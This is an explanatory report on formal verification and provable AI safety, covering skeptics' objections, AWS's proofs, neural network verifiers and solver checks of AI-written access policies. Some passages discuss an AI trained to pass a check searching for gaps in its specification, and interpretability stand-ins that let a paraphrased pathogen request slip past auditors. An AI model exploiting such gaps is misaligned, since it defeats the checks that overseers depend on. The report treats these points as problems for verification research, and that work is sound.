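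On viruses, Dickson asks for more than the task requires. Ammann would compare each protein that a virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject any virus that might enter those cells. She accepts that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that her larger plan for biosecurity is beyond current capabilities. Her check would also miss DNA that someone inserts directly into cells, a route Dickson mentions. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro suggests a simpler approach, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and engineers would prove that the synthesizer makes nothing else. As with an AWS access policy, people would make the hard judgment and the proof would cover only its enforcement. Ammann agrees with Dickson about chatbots. She considers natural language too open a domain for formal safety specifications, and prefers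 applications such as electrical grids and supply chains.

His argument about data is weaker, because a proof does not have to start from one measured state. He says that even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the starting state, and that a multi-year effort at Google mapped only a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. But AWS's RSA proof covers every possible pair of inputs, so nobody has to measure those inputs first.

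Dickson grants that AI will get better at proving theorems but doubts that it will help much with modeling and specification until it is already dangerous. He reasons that human-level AI would be like having many more experts, and experts have already spent millions of hours on the relevant sciences without producing the models that these proofs would need. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives him some support. When language models translate ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, more than 90% of the results have correct syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% have the right meaning. The survey took these figures from earlier studies, so current models may do better. The gap still matters because a verifier cannot detect that it has received the wrong problem.

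His last argument is that proofs about physical systems are hard for outsiders to check. Someone given a proof about a DNA synthesizer still has to establish that the actual machine, including its wiring, matches the one in the proof. People who use a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the system at all. Ammann would use cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but concedes that this also requires hardware that nobody has tampered with. AWS's customers already face a version of this problem, because they have to trust the company's claim that the authorization engine handling their requests is the one it verified.

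Dickson expects formal verification to improve the software that runs power plants and water treatment, and to make drones and self-driving cars safer. His arguments therefore weaken the broad version of provable safety much more than the modest one.

### Other skeptics

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a property-based testing library that about a million developers use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather people worked out directly what could go wrong. He also doubts that verified tools can replace capable agents, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a short loop that queries it for the best next action and carries it out.

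Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, and turned down an offer to co-author it. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but near-future AI in general to argue that they are necessary. This tension appears in Ammann's post, where she wants to contain systems that might be able to exploit human psychology but says the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. She suggests requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one, so that the AI could choose only whether to answer. That could work for some engineering problems, but most requests to an agent have many acceptable answers.

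Other objections are more theoretical. Ammann quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the proof would need a perfect account of what the system does not know. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. NP-completeness is less of a barrier than it sounds, because the basic problem inside every SMT solver is also NP-complete, and AWS's solvers usually answer within seconds.

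*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. But it recommends formal verification for the code that AI writes, the software around an AI model and the measures that contain the model.

### What AWS's components had in common

Of these skeptics, only Mike Dodds has direct experience of AWS's work. He works at Galois, which verified part of AWS's cryptographic library. Dodds likes formal methods and doubts only how widely they apply. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, he observes that their great successes are compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and the small cores of operating systems. All of these have clear boundaries and requirements that are mathematically simple, widely agreed and slow to change. He calls such systems "a tiny and very unrepresentative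 niche".

AWS's verified components shared four features that skeptics say AI systems lack:

- Conventional code. Each instruction in AWS's programs has a defined meaning. A large language model computes its answers from billions of learned numbers, which current tools cannot usefully verify. Code that a model writes, however, is as conventional as any other code.
- Requirements people could state. "The result is *a* × *b*" fits on one line. Galois spent several years trying to formalize the PDF file format, and the result neither matched what existing PDF readers do nor settled what they should do. "Do not mislead the user" would be much harder.
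- Digital surroundings. AWS's environment models describe processors, disks and networks, which engineers build to behave predictably. Agents also deal with people, and with remote servers whose flaws nobody has listed.
- Cooperative authors. AWS's engineers wanted their proofs to be meaningful and looked for gaps themselves. An AI that its developers have trained to pass a check might look for gaps in order to use them.

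Only the broad version of provable safety lacks all four conditions. A checkpoint that limits an agent's payments can be ordinary code with a clear rule and digital inputs, although the agent may still be uncooperative.

### A selected sample

AWS chose which components to verify, so its successes don't represent software in general. Brooker (2022), in *Formal Methods Only Solve Half My Problems*, explains that companies typically use formal methods on interactions and protocols that engineers expect to be especially tricky. Questions about speed and cost mostly require other methods. In his newsletter, Computer Things, the formal methods consultant Hillel Wayne likewise describes engineers applying formal methods to whichever module or piece of the design matters most. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports that by 2015, TLA+ had added significant value on all ten systems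 where Amazon had used it. That result partly reflects how well the engineers chose where to use it.

In *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, Dodds of Galois writes that he usually cannot find a formal methods project that would help a potential client. AWS's cryptographic library was an unusually favorable exception. Most of its code came from OpenSSL, which experts had examined for years, so the proof was the last step after cheaper checks. Dodds calls this "gold plating" and thinks it suits only a few security-critical components at very careful and wealthy organizations. Even for this library, the team needed a page of 30 or 40 caveats to explain what the proofs meant. A proof for any key size took nearly as much work as the earlier proof for fixed sizes, although the two looked almost identical.

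An outage in October 2025 involved a component outside AWS's sample. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an automated system that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address book. One program writes plans for directing traffic, and three copies of a second program, called enactors, apply them. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, but was then delayed for so long that newer plans had replaced it by the time it was applied. Another enactor, which was deleting old plans, then deleted this one just after it went live. As a result, DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia no longer pointed to any servers. New connections failed for almost three hours, and related problems at other AWS services lasted into the next afternoon.

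In a talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard said his team had formal models of many other parts of DynamoDB but none of the system that failed. They built one in TLA+ after the outage and found that the original design was correct. The code had drifted from that design over the years, so Howard thinks a model at the start would not necessarily have helped. The outage therefore illustrates both the gap between design and code and the effect of selection.

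Some of the later disruption came from overload. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had so much work to catch up on that tasks timed out before they finished, which created more work. Brooker and Desai count failures of this kind among the most important causes of cloud downtime, and the usual formal methods do not address them. But measuring how much safer the verified components are would require failure rates for comparable verified and unverified components, which one outage cannot provide.

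### How far the record should change anyone's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose someone gives the broad version of provable safety a 20% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4. If it can work, AWS would very probably (say 0.95) have succeeded with components such as Cedar and RSA. If it cannot, AWS would still probably (say 0.90) have succeeded, because skeptics also expect proof to work on conventional code with clear requirements. AWS's success therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the 20% to only about 21%.

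The table compares this with two other cases. All the probabilities are illustrative, not estimates from data.

| Hypothesis and evidence | Probability of the evidence if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The broad version can work; AWS succeeded on components it chose | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 20% | 21% |
| The broad version can work; AWS succeeded on components drawn at random (imaginary) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 20% | 60% |
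| Proof can be worthwhile in large production systems; AWS succeeded on components it chose | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 50% | 90% |

The hypothetical random sample would be more informative because it would include software with vague requirements, where skeptics expect proof to fail. The last row shows that AWS's actual record is instead strong evidence that proof can be worthwhile in industry, which many engineers used to doubt.

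The exact numbers matter less than the ratio of 0.95 to 0.90, which is close to 1. If skeptics had given AWS only a 70% chance of success, the 20% would rise to about 25%. A ratio near 1 also means AWS's record is not evidence against the broad version. Dickson argues against that version by pointing to the lack of examples. A proof that a drone cannot cause harm would be extremely valuable, he argues, so if such proofs were remotely practical, some would already exist. This was a reasonable argument in 2024, but the high cost of proof could also explain why there were none.

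More decisive evidence would come from testing a case where the two sides expect different results, such as whether a guarantee about an agent in an open setting holds in use. Hatfield-Dodds says he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing his bet on the subject.

### Design and cost

Advocates of the modest version can accept that AWS chose software suited to verification, because they would do the same. The gatekeeper they want between an AI and the world can be a small component with clear rules. AWS likewise designed Cedar from the start so that software could analyze it. AWS's record is the right evidence for components like these, and it is encouraging. But designing a component for verification does not help when the difficulty is knowing what rule it should enforce.

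The old objection about cost has also weakened, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that AI coding agents may weaken it further. After the outage, for example, Howard's team used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to help write the TLA+ model, suggest properties to check and compare the model with the production code. Engineers had fixed the bug and validated the fix two days after the outage. However, the comparison did not prove that the code matched the model, and some of the mismatches Amazon Q reported were deliberate simplifications in the model.

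In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), the computer scientist Murat Demirbas describes asking ChatGPT to translate another engineer's model of the outage into TLA+. The translation treated an enactor's work as a single uninterruptible step, so the bug could not occur in it. Demirbas split the work into three steps, and the model checker found the failure. ChatGPT saved him time, but he had to know that the work needed to be modeled as separate steps.

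Dodds suspects that once a good specification exists, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". If AI greatly reduces that expense, he thinks engineers will quickly verify every compiler and operating system core, and then get stuck on systems whose requirements nobody can state.

### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Ammann largely accepts that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model, and Dickson wants engineers to verify critical infrastructure code. The main questions still in dispute are:

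- Does safety require guarantees about the model itself, or is it enough to verify the code it writes and the systems around it?
- Which harms can people express as rules that software can check, and how much useful work would those rules block?
- Can a model of people and physical processes be cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to prove something useful?
- Can AI help write specifications and world models without introducing errors that people fail to notice?
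- How much of the danger from an agent passes through a checkpoint that engineers can verify, and how much goes around it or consists of actions the rules allow?
- Do the guarantees still hold when the AI that writes the code or the proof is looking for weaknesses in the specification?

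## Whether the model itself can be verified

AWS proved its RSA code correct against a specification that engineers had written. Nobody writes such a specification for a neural network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network scores well on a large set of examples. Two networks can score equally well with very different weights.

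A trained network is a precise mathematical object, since its output is computed from its weights and input by arithmetic. Theorems about networks usually have the form "for every input in the set *X*, the output is in the set *Y*", but a good *Y* can be hard to define. To prove that a language model does no harm, someone would have to define the set of harmless replies, and the same paragraph of chemistry may help a student or a poisoner. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately uses the term "properties" of networks instead of "specifications". A property covers one aspect of a network's behavior, so a network that has it can still be wrong in every other respect.

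Some neural networks have inputs simple enough that researchers can write useful formal properties for them. ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, takes five numbers describing the situation in the air, and researchers have written ten properties for it. A network that classifies photographs takes thousands of inputs, and nobody has a formula that defines which photographs contain a cat.

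The size of neural networks is also a problem. Daggitt (2026) warns in conference slides that merely writing a network down in a proof assistant such as Lean may crash the proof assistant. Researchers have therefore built separate verifiers for networks, and the property they check most often doesn't require defining what the network is meant to recognize, such as a cat.

### Local robustness

Suppose a network gives each class *j* a score *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) on input *x* and answers with the highest-scoring class. Let *c* be its answer on a particular input *x*<sub>0</sub>. The network is locally robust at *x*<sub>0</sub> with radius ε if

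*f*<sub>*c*</sub>(*x*) > *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) for every other class *j* and every *x* whose entries each differ from those of *x*<sub>0</sub> by at most ε.

In other words, no change of at most ε to each input number changes the answer. In a digital photograph, each number is the brightness of one color at one pixel, and an ε of 1/255 lets each number move one step on the usual 256-level scale. Even a 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 such numbers. If each can go up, go down or stay the same, there are up to 3<sup>3072</sup> altered images, a 1,466-digit number and far too many to test.

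The definition of robustness does not require the answer to be right, so a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. A proof that a network is robust for one photograph also does not guarantee that it is robust for another.

Verifiers prove local robustness by bound propagation, which starts with limits on the input and computes limits on each layer's output in turn. For example, suppose a toy network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, and its output *y* is the sum of two units, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. We want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. That is true but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows for both units being 1 at once, which can't happen.

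Better verifiers bound the values in the network with straight lines instead of plain ranges. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, *x* cancels and the limit on *y* is 1, which proves the property.

The lines also get loose in deep networks, so verifiers use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In the toy network, the second unit is 0 whenever *x* is at least 0, and the first is 0 whenever *x* is at most 0, so plain ranges now give a limit of 1 in both cases. A verifier keeps splitting the cases it cannot settle until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time. Each split can double the number of cases, so a hundred undecided units could produce 2<sup>100</sup> cases.

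### What network verifiers can handle

Researchers in neural network verification hold a yearly competition, most recently in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The largest network listed is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on that network. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change.

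Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify because their attention layers combine values in more complicated ways than ReLU does. The competition included two small vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, less than a thousandth of VGGNet16's size. With 100 seconds per image and an ε of 1/255, the winner proved 123 of 200 properties. The benchmark's designers had removed the images that simple bounds could handle, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten faulty answers elsewhere in the competition. This benchmark may not reveal false proofs, because its designers had also removed the images for which they could find a counterexample.

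The competition's closest benchmark to a chatbot is a set of classifiers for medical queries and for questions such as "are you a robot?". A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to classify the sentence. The verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in a box that contains several paraphrases of a sentence. The winner settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. The proofs cover only the small classifier and assume that the language model places every relevant paraphrase inside the box.

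Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces their accuracy. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of 2/255, classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and the winning verifier can prove 66.0% both correct and robust. For a network of the same design trained to withstand 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

These proofs also have a larger trusted base than AWS's proof of RSA. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that existing techniques cannot certify that the software running a network is free of faults. The largest networks in the paper's benchmark of C programs have 170,000 parameters. AWS had the same gap with TLA+, which checked its designs but not the code that implemented them.

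The verifiers themselves contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, placed second and gave no wrong answers. Its success is good evidence that AI can speed up this kind of engineering, but relying on it means trusting AI-written code. A verifier can remove the need for that trust by producing a proof for a small checker to confirm. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built such a checker for the verifier Marabou, and Ladner and colleagues hope to require proofs from all competitors eventually.

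### Compact proofs

Local robustness covers only inputs close to a given one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves how accurate a model is over all its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network has learned, and the paper's idea is that someone who knows the algorithm can write a shorter proof.

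Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 64<sup>4</sup> possible inputs, about 17 million, are few enough to test them all. The models learned a simple method. They give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, then copy whichever number gets the most attention.

Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the model's weights, and a theorem that this bound is valid for any weights. A mistaken explanation of the model's algorithm can therefore weaken the bound but cannot make it false. Where the explanation is incomplete, the program uses the worst case. The table shows averages over the 151 models.

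| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs the model on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The division of the model into three parts | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| The learned algorithm as well | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs are weaker because the algorithm only approximates what the weights do. The rest of what they do looks like noise and does little damage in practice, but a proof must allow for all the errors pushing in the same direction. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and identify them as a key obstacle. One proof, about as long as the shortest in the table but with a cruder treatment of the noise, guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy.

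A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible prompts of ten tokens. A proof about all of them has to rely on some understanding of the model.

### From toy models to GPT-2

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers that add numbers as on a clock face, where the count wraps around. These transformers contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a type of layer that the models in the first compact proofs lacked. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found that each unit of the MLP in effect computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and they used this to seek a useful bound without checking every input.

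People still had to work out each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how a crosscoder could in principle supply one automatically. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity, across many layers, in terms of a limited number of features. The proof bounds the error of this description layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ *K* × (error before it) + new error from the layer,

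where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If *K* were 2 in each of 12 layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 41 even if no layer added anything. In the paper's experiments, on language models that write children's stories, the bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but guarantee nothing about the full model.

Two papers from September 2026 extend verification to GPT-2. One of them, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certifies that the complete 124-million-parameter model's most likely next token stays the same under very small changes to the numbers that encode a prompt. The method checks the 20 strongest candidates directly and uses a cruder bound to rule out the rest of the vocabulary. In one setting it succeeded for 25 of 50 samples. This is an advance because it covers a whole language model rather than a toy, but the result is again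 local robustness for one token of the reply.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) asks whether people can trust interpretations of a model. Safety auditors often read a model through a stand-in, a network that imitates one of the model's layers using features that people can label. In one of the paper's examples, the stand-in's main features for a request about cultivating a pathogen are related to pathogens, but after a slight paraphrase they are related to workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the labels would let the paraphrased request through.

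They then proved limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the GPT-2 layer it imitates when someone replaces words with synonyms. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind reduced this limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably survived the substitutions. This is partly because GPT-2 itself changed its prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word.

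To cover a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately and then showing that every possible output of one block falls within the inputs covered by the next block's proof. AWS's engineers similarly reason about large systems one component at a time. The method does not yet work for GPT-2, where the proven input range at one layer is about five times too small.

Better AI provers will help verify models, but perhaps less than they have helped with mathematics, because a prover can find a short proof only if one exists. If much of what a network does has no simpler description than its weights, any short proof about the network will give only a weak guarantee.

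### Guarantees that do not depend on the weights

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI can accept almost everything above, because the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose concern a model's outputs, not its weights. AWS's experience supports this approach, since it is far easier to prove something about one finished program than about everything the model might write.

The reply leaves a lot unverified, though. Even after a check approves a thousand outputs, we don't know whether the model is honest or what it will attempt next. The check also can't guarantee that the model will finish the job, because it can only reject bad work. And someone still has to define acceptable output, so the problem of the missing *Y* returns whenever the output is advice or conversation. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work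 would remain if developers limited AI to tasks with verifiable answers. That seems the right question, because the value of the approach depends on the answer.

Proofs about a model's weights would be most valuable for properties that cannot be established by checking outputs one at a time. Suppose a bank wants its model's loan decisions never to depend on the applicant's name. This can be stated formally as a requirement that any two applications differing only in the name get the same decision. Someone who sees one decision cannot tell whether another name would have changed it. Verifiers can already check some properties of this kind for small networks, such as whether a larger input always gives a larger output.

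A proof of such a property for a language model in commercial use, covering every application up to a realistic length, would seriously weaken the skeptics' case. An earlier sign would be a block-by-block proof for all of GPT-2, or a capable language model trained for verification with little loss of ability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) raises harder questions that none of these results would settle, including whether anyone can prove that a model lacks a particular dangerous capability, or verify claims about its values and goals. Researchers need to define these properties before they can start on a proof.

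## Checking access policies and cloud configurations that AI writes

Access policies are the AI-written text most similar to what AWS already checks by proof. A policy is short and written in a language with exact semantics, so software can check whether it satisfies a given rule for every possible request, whether a person or a model wrote it. AWS does this with Zelkova, its solver-based tool for analyzing customers' policies.

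Faulty policies can do serious damage. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, cite incidents at Dow Jones, Verizon and Microsoft in which misconfigured cloud services exposed customers' data. The services followed their configurations, which did not match what the administrators believed they had written.

### How Zelkova turns a policy into a formula

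Every request to AWS has attributes, including the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource, and further facts called condition keys, such as the requester's IP address. A policy is a list of statements that each allow or deny certain requests. AWS grants a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, illustrate the method with a folder of files for a university course, cs240. The steps are:

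1. Zelkova assigns a variable to each attribute, such as *p* for the principal, *a* for the action and *r* for the resource.
2. It turns each statement into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the statement matches. A statement that lets everyone read the folder becomes *a* = read ∧ *r* matches `cs240/*`, where ∧ means "and" and the asterisk stands for any text.
3. It joins the allow statements with "or", then adds "and not" for the deny statements. Suppose policy Y lets everyone read the folder but denies students the answers. Its formula is (*a* = read ∧ *r* matches `cs240/*`) ∧ ¬(*a* = read ∧ *p* = students ∧ *r* = `cs240/Answer.pdf`), where ¬ means "not".
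4. It turns the user's question into a formula too. Let X be a stricter policy, which lets students read only the exam and teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. To find out whether Y allows anything that X does not, Zelkova forms Y ∧ ¬X.
5. An SMT solver searches for values that make this formula true.

Here a solution exists, such as a stranger reading the class roster. Policy Y has made the folder public, which its author probably did not intend. The reverse formula, X ∧ ¬Y, has no solution, so Y allows everything X allows and more.

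Much of the work is matching text patterns. For example, Zelkova encodes the pattern `ab*bc` by requiring that the text begin with "ab", end with "bc" and not be "abc", which meets the first two conditions but does not fit the pattern. Such wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as NP-complete, but real policies are much easier to check. In a random sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. If none finishes in time, it returns "unknown".

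Zelkova's solver calls grew from a thousand a day to a billion within about five years. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* also reports more than a billion calls a day for AWS, including checks on code and hardware. The number is so high largely because AWS analyzes policies automatically whenever a customer changes them, and again periodically.

### A policy that AI rewrote

Suppose a company keeps files in S3 and has two private networks on AWS, vpc-a and vpc-b. Its policy P lets anyone read the files if the request comes from vpc-a. An administrator asks an AI model to tidy up the policy. The model returns Q, which allows reads if the source network is not vpc-b. For a company with two networks, the two rules sound equivalent, and a test from each network would reveal no difference:

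| Source network of the request | Old policy P | New policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| vpc-a | Allows | Allows |
| vpc-b | Denies | Denies |
| Another network, such as vpc-c | Denies | Allows |
| None | Denies | Allows |

The last row follows from AWS's rule for missing condition keys. P tests the key `aws:SourceVpc` with `StringEquals`, and Q tests it with `StringNotEquals`. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, when a request lacks the key, an ordinary comparison such as `StringEquals` is false and a negated one such as `StringNotEquals` is true. Requests without this key are common, because AWS includes it only when the requester connects through a VPC endpoint, a private link between a customer's network and an AWS service. Requests to AWS's public addresses do not have it.

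Let *e* mean "the request has a source network", and let *n* be the name of that network. Without the parts that the two policies share, the formulas are as follows, where ∨ means "or":

P: *e* ∧ *n* = vpc-a

Q: ¬*e* ∨ *n* ≠ vpc-b

To find out what the rewrite adds, the solver looks for a solution to Q ∧ ¬P, which simplifies to

¬*e* ∨ (*n* ≠ vpc-a ∧ *n* ≠ vpc-b).

Making *e* false is enough to produce a counterexample, which is a read request with no source network that Q allows and P denies. Under Q, anyone on the internet could read the files unless another safeguard stopped them.

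The solver might instead return a request from vpc-c. An administrator who fixed only that case would leave the files open to the internet, so the check has to run again after every fix. The reverse check, P ∧ ¬Q, has no solution because *n* would have to be both vpc-a and vpc-b. The rewrite therefore takes no access away.

This result depends on encoding AWS's rule correctly. Backes and colleagues give a general formula for conditions that requires the key to be present. If that formula were applied literally to `StringNotEquals`, the analysis would miss the request with no source network. The printed formula is a simplification, since Zelkova supports AWS's full list of operators, but a mistake in the encoding could make a dangerous policy look safe.

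As with Cedar's analyses, users also have to trust the solver, but only when it reports that no counterexample exists. A counterexample is a specific request, so anyone can confirm it by evaluating both policies on that request.

### Checks against a bound

A solver checks a policy by comparing it with a bound on what the policy may allow. In Zelkova, users can write this bound as another policy, so they do not have to learn a logical notation. For instance, to require that reads come only from the university's network, an administrator writes a policy that allows reads only from that network and all other actions from anywhere. A new policy passes if it allows nothing outside this bound.

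AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, a service built on Zelkova, offers ready-made checks for new, forbidden and public access. The table also lists a check for required access.

| Question about a new policy Q | What counts as a violation | Where the bound comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Does it grant new access? | A request that Q allows and the old policy denies | The old policy |
| Does it grant forbidden access? | A request that Q allows and that is on the forbidden list | The customer |
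| Does it grant public access? | Access that meets AWS's definition of "public" | AWS |
| Does it keep required access? | A required request that Q denies | The customer or an AWS service |

The last check matters for AI-written policies because a policy that grants nothing passes the other three. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, uses Zelkova in this way to confirm that a new customer's policy grants the permissions GuardDuty needs.

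AWS defined "public access" so that customers would not have to. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that, under one condition of the definition, Zelkova treats a policy as public if it allows access from more than a set number of IP addresses. When someone tries to attach a new policy to a storage bucket, S3 first runs Zelkova on it, and S3 Block Public Access uses the result to stop customers from exposing their data.

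If the solvers run out of time, AWS treats the bucket as public and locks it down. This protects the data but can shut out legitimate users. A solver update that is faster on average can still shut them out if it times out on a policy that the old version could handle. AWS found such cases when it tested a new version of one solver, so it added the new version but kept the old one running.

Most customers never write a bound, so Access Analyzer also lists who outside the customer's account or organization has access to what. A person then decides whether each item is intended. In one of AWS's examples, a policy has two allow statements and a deny statement with an exception. The tool reduces it to three findings, such as "requests from organization o-2 have access". The findings cover all access that the policy grants but sometimes overstate it, because an exact list would need exceptions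 that make it harder to read.

Some companies have built similar tools themselves. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes an AWS policy checker built on Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft. Stedi, a software company, uses it to show that its employees can never access customers' data. This rule suits formal checking because it is short and has no exceptions.

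### Networks and templates

A policy that trusts vpc-a gives little protection if outsiders can get into vpc-a. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) describes a second AWS tool, Tiros, alongside Zelkova. Tiros analyzes a network's configuration, including its routes and firewall rules, to determine which connections are possible. Without sending any traffic, it can establish, for example, whether anyone on the internet could connect to a database server.

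AI models also write infrastructure templates, files that list the servers, networks, storage and permissions a cloud system should have. Terraform is the most common language for them. Since a template can contain access policies, Zelkova's methods can check those policies before the system is deployed. The talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (2022) calls this the "killer use-case" for formal methods in the cloud.

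Widely used template scanners such as Checkov instead look for known patterns of bad configuration. Backes and colleagues warn that pattern checks on policies are unsound, meaning they can miss real violations, because they do not fully account for what the policy language means. In the example of policies P and Q, a scanner that flagged every policy open to "anyone" would flag both, while one that accepted any policy with a condition on the source network would accept both.

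Measurements of AI-written templates are less informative than those of policies. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) cites the IaC-Eval benchmark, on which GPT-4 wrote a correct Terraform template on the first try in 19.36% of cases, compared with 86.6% on Python benchmarks. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure mainly shows that templates were then much harder for models than ordinary code. IaC-Eval recorded only success or failure. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) added a local simulated cloud for testing the templates and a classification of the errors.

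A template can also work but be insecure. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) points out that IaC-Eval and similar benchmarks do not establish whether a template is secure. A fair comparison of models by security warnings has to adjust for how much each model builds. In *Compared to What?* (2026), the small model phi3 had the fewest warnings in total but the most per resource, and the most capable setup looked worst on some counts simply because it wrote the most code.

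### How often AI-written policies are wrong

Policies can be checked much more strictly, because a solver can determine whether the model's version allows exactly the same requests as a policy known to be right. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4 and 47 AWS policies. When they described a policy loosely in English, the model's version usually allowed some requests the original denied and denied others the original allowed. Writing the requirements in a structured notation gave better results in most cases.

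When a model writes an incorrect policy from a loose description, it is unclear whether the error came from the model or the description. The study by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers reduced this problem by having models write their own descriptions. Each model explained an AWS policy in English, then rebuilt the policy from only that explanation. Across 587 policies, models without step-by-step reasoning produced a policy equivalent to the original in 15.4% to 45.8% of cases. The rates for reasoning models ranged from 36.0% to 93.7%, and Grok 3 had the highest.

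The same models were surprisingly poor at applying a policy they could see. Given 20 requests per policy, half of which should be allowed, the reasoning models predicted the right decision 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models probably do better, but asking one model to approve another's policy looks like a poor substitute for checking it with a solver.

People also struggle to understand policies. In the same paper's user study, participants reviewed changes to policies and got only 39% of answers right on the hardest task. Accuracy rose to 93% when they had a tool called PolicySummarizer. The tool computes the set of allowed requests as a text pattern, which a language model then simplifies. If the simplified pattern differs too much from the exact one, the tool shows the exact one instead. A company that relies on staff to read AI-written policies in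 their raw form may therefore be less protected than it thinks.

### What solver feedback changes

A solver can also help a model correct its mistakes. For *CloudFix*, Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) collected 282 faulty policies from an AWS support forum. For each policy, they generated a list of requests that the repaired version had to allow or deny. A model had up to five attempts at a repair, and a solver graded each attempt. In half the experiment, the model also received a solver report that matched each wrong decision to the statement that caused it.

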